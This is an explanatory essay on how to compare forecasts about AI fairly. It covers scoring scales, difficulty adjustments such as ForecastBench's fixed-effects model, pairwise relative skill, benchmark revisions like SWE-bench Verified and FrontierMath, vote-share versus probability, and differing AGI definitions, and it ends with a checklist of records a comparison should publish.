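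If two groups forecast different events, no statistical correction can make their results comparable. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, once gave a 25 per cent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, barring a catastrophe before such advanced AI existed. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.13 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. AI could take over without killing that many people, or kill that many without taking over. The gap is wide enough that the two groups would probably disagree about a shared question too, but nobody can say by how much.

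Scores can depend much more on the questions than on the forecaster. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven language models 40 questions from each of three sources. Differences between questions explained 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in Brier scores, while differences between models explained 0.8 to 7.5 per cent. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62 per cent of the variation on ForecastBench to question difficulty. Seven models are too few to measure the models' share well, and human teams may differ from one another more than language models do. But if the figures are similar for forecasts about AI, readers can learn little about who forecasts better by comparing raw averages from different question sets.

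Scores also depend on when the forecast is measured. Metaculus can score its crowd's forecast as it stood when the question resolved, or average the score over the time the question was open. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* uses the average because it contains more information. Suppose a crowd says 50 per cent for 99 days and 95 per cent on the hundredth, and the event then happens. Its Brier score is 0.003 at resolution and 0.248 averaged over the 100 days.

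Forecasters' information has to match in how it was prepared as well as in its date. Jenkins and Cardei took questions that had already resolved and had a language model write briefings on them, in steps from neutral background to a full analysis. In one version the writer knew the outcome but was told not to state it, and in the other it did not know. The seven forecasting models raised their average probability for the true answer from 52 to 69 per cent with the informed writer's briefings, but only to 57 per cent with the blind writer's. An audit found explicit leaks in just 1.67 per cent of the informed briefings, so reading them for hints would not have exposed the problem. The informed writer may have given the answer away through its choice of evidence, or the blind writer may simply have found weaker evidence. Either way, an organiser can't compare results from the two kinds of briefing.

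Improvements between rounds are no easier to compare, because a team that starts well has less room to improve. If Team A raises its average probability for the true answers from 90 to 95 per cent and Team B goes from 50 to 70, Team B has gained 15 points more, but Team A has closed half of its gap to 100 per cent and Team B only two-fifths. Jenkins and Cardei recommend reporting both figures. They also found that models with higher starting accuracy improved more on some sets of questions and less on others, so a correction worked out on one set may not suit another.

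Even a change of scale can alter a conclusion. ForecastBench now reports the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, reports that switching to this scale moved the projected date at which AI systems would catch up with superforecasters from March to May 2027. The institute fitted a straight line to the same data both times, but a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. The two-month shift is trivial compared with the confidence intervals, which are about two years wide, but it shows that a projected date depends on the scale used.

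Kučinskas and his co-authors also wrote that the new scale leaves the ranking unchanged. That is true within one set of questions, but ForecastBench averages two sets, and Murphy points out that the order can then differ. In this invented case, Team X leads on the index and Team Y on the Brier score:

| | Brier score, market questions | Brier score, dataset questions | Average Brier score | Average index |
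|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team X | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.095 | 70.6 |
| Team Y | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 70.0 |

The original post also called the index strictly proper. After a reader questioned this, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for giving more extreme probabilities than they believe. Murphy notes that the problem shrinks as the number of questions grows.

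### An easy round and a hard round

Suppose Team 1 has an average Brier score of 0.10 in an easy round, and Team 2 has 0.18 in a hard one. Team 1 looks much better. But a reference forecaster took part in both rounds:

| | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 0.10 | – |
| Team 2 | – | 0.18 |
| Reference | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Team's lead over the reference | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Team 2 is ahead by 0.02 because it beat the reference by more. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) makes the same kind of correction for people in forecasting tournaments by subtracting the crowd median's Brier score from each forecaster's.

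This reasoning assumes that the reference is equally good in both rounds. If the reference was a crowd of 200 people in the easy round and 20 in the hard one, it may have got worse. Suppose a crowd as good as the first would have scored 0.19 in the hard round. Team 2's lead over it would then be only 0.01, and Team 1 would be ahead.

Chance could also account for a gap of 0.02. If each round has 60 independent questions, and the difference between team and reference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, each lead has a standard error of 0.019. The gap between the two leads has a standard error of 0.027, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07.

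Murphy's results supply a real case. He tested his own forecasting agent, BLF, on two past rounds of ForecastBench. Of its rivals, Cassi AI's system had entered both rounds, xAI's Grok 4.20 only the October round and Foresight-32B only the November one. He also scored a baseline made of market prices and past frequencies. The table gives the Brier Index, for which higher is better:

| | October 2025 | November 2025 |
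|---|---|---|
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | – |
| Foresight-32B | – | 69.3 |
| Baseline | 69.0 | 70.8 |

Grok leads Foresight by 1.2 points on the raw scores. The lead is 3.0 points with the baseline as the reference, 1.0 with Cassi and 4.2 with BLF. Grok is ahead with all three references, but the size of its lead varies because each reference gives a different estimate of the rounds' relative difficulty. November was easier judging by BLF and the baseline, and very slightly harder judging by Cassi. An organiser should therefore use several references and report how much the result varies.

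The same table shows why comparing forecasters on shared questions is better than any correction. BLF scored 73.3 over both rounds, 2.8 points above Grok's score from the one round it entered. In that shared round, the gap was half as large, and Murphy found that it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

A fixed computer program is an attractive reference because an organiser can run it again in every round. Metaculus does something similar for AI models. Its skill scale sets OpenAI's GPT-4o at zero, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But a model's information about the world goes out of date even if its code stays the same, and its owner may withdraw the model.

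### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench extends the two-round calculation to hundreds of forecasters and thousands of questions. For questions generated from data series, the Forecasting Research Institute fits what statisticians call a two-way fixed effects model:

Brier score of forecaster i on question j = αᵢ + γⱼ + error

Here αᵢ describes the forecaster and γⱼ the difficulty of the question. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together. The adjusted score then removes each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty:

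adjusted Brier score = Brier score − γⱼ + average γ

In the two-round example, judging by the reference's scores, the hard round is 0.10 more difficult than the easy one. If both rounds have the same number of questions, each round's difficulty is 0.05 from the average. The adjusted scores are 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 for Team 1, 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13 for Team 2 and 0.17 for the reference.

For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench's main ranking measures difficulty directly. It uses the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due:

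γⱼ = (market price − outcome)²

If the market probability is 70 per cent and the event happens, the difficulty is 0.09. A team that forecast 80 per cent has a Brier score of 0.04, which is 0.05 better than the market's.

This adjustment appears to be much better than none. According to Dominus, the institute tested it on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores and 0.81 for peer scores. The adjustment's weak points are its assumptions about the forecasters who connect one round to another.

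When two forecasters share no questions, they can be compared only through a chain of other forecasters, each sharing questions with the next. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the institute called their relative performance "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Each link in the chain adds error. Four links with independent standard errors of 0.01, for example, would give the comparison a standard error of 0.02, as large as the gap the institute reported between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Good Judgment makes the same objection, and its commercial interest doesn't weaken the argument here.

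Linking comparisons through an ageing language model causes a more systematic error if the model's forecasts get worse as its training data goes out of date. New questions then look harder than they are, and new entrants look better than they are. ForecastBench guards against this by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

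The adjustment also assumes that a harder question raises everyone's score by the same amount. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, tested this on 423,396 forecasts of market questions. When the market's squared error rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore makes the average forecaster look about 0.033 better on the harder questions. The effect is smaller for strong forecasters, and Dominus estimates it changes the superforecasters' result by only 0.0006. Dominus published the code, but nobody else appears to have checked these figures.

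Finally, the published index changes as questions resolve, because their average difficulty changes. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the resolved questions had become harder on average. By Dominus's account, the superforecasters' lead over the market had stayed at 0.0173. Comparing an AI system's August index with the superforecasters' April index would therefore be a mistake, even though both come from the same website.

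A more flexible approach uses item response theory from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who took different tests. *An IRT forecasting model* estimates each forecaster's expertise, each event's difficulty, and how sharply each event separates good forecasters from bad (its discrimination). It doesn't assume that difficulty affects everyone equally, but it requires estimating more quantities, and a contest with five teams and 60 questions would probably not provide enough data.

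### Pairwise relative skill

Epidemiologists have a different method for teams that skip questions. They compare every pair of models on the questions that both answered, using a ratio of average weighted interval scores (WIS):

ratio of i to j = i's average WIS ÷ j's average WIS

A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios to all n entrants, including itself:

relative skill of i = (ratio to 1 × ratio to 2 × … × ratio to n)^(1/n)

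Dividing by the baseline's relative skill gives the baseline a value of 1. Suppose two teams and a baseline forecast incident counts, and each pair shares only some of the questions:

| Pair | Average WIS on shared questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Team A and Team B | 20 and 25 | 0.80 |
| Team A and baseline | 30 and 30 | 1.00 |
| Team B and baseline | 45 and 40 | 1.125 |

Team A's relative skill is (1 × 0.80 × 1.00)^(1/3) = 0.93. Team B's is 1.12 and the baseline's is 0.96. After dividing by the baseline's 0.96, Team A gets 0.97 and Team B gets 1.17, where lower is better. Team A tied with the baseline on the questions they shared, but it finishes slightly ahead because it beat Team B by a wider margin than the baseline did.

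That last step is also a weakness, because Team A would have scored exactly 1.00 with the same forecasts if Team B had not entered. The method gives no ratio for two teams that share no questions, and an unreliable one for two that share few. Ratios also become erratic when scores are close to zero, as they will be for rare types of incident. A team with an average WIS of 0.02 looks twice as good as one with 0.04, though both teams' forecasts may be nearly perfect.

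Relative skill and ForecastBench's adjustment both overrate a team that forecasts only when it has inside knowledge, because every question it shares with a rival is one on which it is strong. A minimum rate of participation is a better defence against this selective skipping. ForecastBench requires forecasts on 95 per cent of questions and fills each gap with a forecast of 50 per cent. A team that averages a Brier score of 0.10 on the questions it answers and leaves one in twenty blank would finish with 0.1075. Filling the gaps with a baseline forecast, as in the 2027 calendar, penalises an honest absence less when the baseline is good.

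Results can also depend on whether the organiser subtracts the reference's error from each team's or divides by it. In the two-round example, subtraction makes Team 2's lead over the reference twice Team 1's, while division puts the teams almost level, at 0.82 and 0.83. Subtraction is appropriate when a round's difficulty adds the same amount to everyone's error, and division when it multiplies everyone's error by the same factor. If the organiser doesn't know which applies, a result that holds under both calculations is more trustworthy.

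### When the benchmark changes

Adjusting for difficulty assumes that both groups forecast a stable quantity. Four cases from 2026 show that an AI benchmark can easily change after forecasts are submitted.

METR revised how it calculates time horizons, its estimates of the length of task that a model can complete. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate. A correction in March, which METR describes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A full 20 per cent cut would reduce 320 minutes to 256, so the answer to "Has any model reached five hours?" could change even though the models had not. The resolution rules should name the version of METR's method and a dated copy of its table. The same applies to baselines, because a trend drawn through January's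 figures will be too high for an outcome measured in April.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, is part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. A model that solves 30 problems would score 60 per cent on a set of 50 and about 70 per cent on a set of 43. A forecast question should therefore name the version of the test. If the publisher replaces that version, the organiser can score the models on the problems that both versions share, if the rules already allow it. Otherwise the organiser will have to choose between two answers when everyone can see which teams each answer favours.

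Third, scores can depend on the software that connects a model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 asks AI systems to work out unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives one model two scores on the same day: 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. A team that forecast 65 per cent and a team that forecast 98 could both claim success. The foundation treats the standard score as the like-for-like figure, and an organiser who wants to compare models should do the same. To find out the best that a model can achieve, an organiser should ask for the highest score under any permitted software. The rules should also limit the number of attempts and the cost, since both can affect scores too.

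OpenAI went further and withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 per cent of the set. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. In September Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

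The audit casts doubt on the earlier result that forecasters were too optimistic about AI. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 88 per cent in the AI Digest survey and 87 per cent from Pimpale and colleagues, while the best score was 80.9. The audit's percentages imply that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. If the tests for those problems rejected every correct solution, a model that solved everything properly would have scored about 84 per cent. Some of the forecasters' apparent optimism about AI may therefore have been misplaced trust in the test. However, 84 per cent is not a firm ceiling, because models that had seen the problems could have passed the faulty tests from memory.

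The rules for such a benchmark should name an independent laboratory that will run the test even if AI companies stop reporting scores. If someone discovers faults in the benchmark after teams have submitted their forecasts, the organiser should resolve the question by the original rules and publish a second result that excludes the faulty problems. Cancelling the question would discard evidence and encourage losing teams to look for faults.

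### A share of votes and a probability

Two forecasts can also look alike but mean different things. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent of panellists, but the institute first reported that experts saw a 23 per cent chance of that scenario.

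A critic objected in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55 per cent of the vote might well have a 90 per cent chance of winning. Likewise, two panellists could both answer 23 for "rapid" while expecting different results. One might be certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose it, which would leave almost no chance of its being the most popular choice. The other might see a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 per cent chance that no one will.

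One of the report's authors defended the original presentation as an appeal to a panel's collective judgement, a recognised way to settle questions that have no objective answer. This defence works in the special case where the panel will be unanimous and each panellist reports the average share they expect, because the share then equals the probability. But each of the three descriptions combines many abilities, from writing novels to unloading dishwashers, so a split vote seems more likely. The institute had accepted the correction by early December, and its report now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

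The critic also complained that the slowest option was already ambitious. It included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and no option described slower progress. The report's author replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That reading of "best matching" is reasonable for someone choosing between the options, but it makes the results harder to compare with other forecasts, because a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects all of those abilities or hardly any of them.

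An organiser who wants a probability can ask for one directly: "What is the chance that more panellists will choose 'rapid' than either of the other options?" The predicted share is still useful, but it is a numerical forecast, so it needs quantiles and the WIS and can't go into a table of Brier scores for yes-or-no forecasts.

### Which AGI?

People set dates for AGI side by side more often than any other forecasts, but the definitions behind those dates differ widely. Sarma and colleagues separate three targets: what AI can do, how far the economy has put it to use, and how much society has changed. The choice of definition affects both the dates and how fast opinion seems to be moving. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came forward by 13 years, while the date for the full automation of labour came forward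 by 48, from 2164 to 2116. Even under a single definition, framing the question differently can shift the answer by another ten to 15 years.

The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament also gave very different answers under different definitions. In a survey at the end, they gave a 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or cause a comparably profound transformation. They gave 3.75 per cent to "transformative AI", which required world output in one year to be more than 15 per cent above its previous peak. When the organisers fed superforecasters' estimates of computing costs, spending and efficiency into the Biological Anchors model, the model produced a probability of about 35 per cent for transformative AI by the same year. Part of the gap between 3.75 and 35 per cent arises because the organisers kept Ajeya Cotra's assumptions about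 how much computing power would be needed. A table listing both numbers as the superforecasters' view of 2070 would be accurate, but it would mislead readers who didn't know how each was produced.

A forecast date can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. The expert panel's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of that, and whose median date is 2050 if AGI does arrive this century, sees only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

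An organiser could link two AGI forecasts that use different definitions by asking the same group to forecast under both and comparing the answers. This would give a rough conversion for that group at that time. Sarma and colleagues caution that much disagreement remains even among people who share a definition and the same data, so better definitions will not make all the dates agree.

### What a comparison should publish

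Most of these corrections are possible only if the organiser has kept the right records. To let others link its results to later ones, a comparison should publish:

- the full text of every question, its answer, and dated copies of the sources that settled it;
- the version of each benchmark or database, with the test software, number of attempts and cost limit;
- every forecast from every team, with the time of submission, and not just the averages;
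- what each team could see, including market prices, rivals' forecasts and any briefing, and whether the briefing's writer knew the outcome;
- the scoring formula, its scale and any limits on extreme forecasts, with each team's score on each question;
- a list of missing forecasts and annulled questions, with the reasons and the rule for filling gaps;
- the entrants, their members' backgrounds, and the models and data they used;
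- the forecasts of at least two simple baselines, with code that others can run in later rounds;
- any difficulty estimates, with the date of the calculation and the forecasters behind them;
- for risks and AGI, the exact definition, any condition attached, and whether the number is a probability, a share of votes or the output of a model.

The organiser should also plan how to link the rounds before the first one starts. The simplest way is to invite several of the same teams back each year, run the same baselines, and repeat a block of questions with only the dates changed. Ten repeated questions are too few to measure a small difference in skill, but enough to show whether the new round was obviously easier than the old one.
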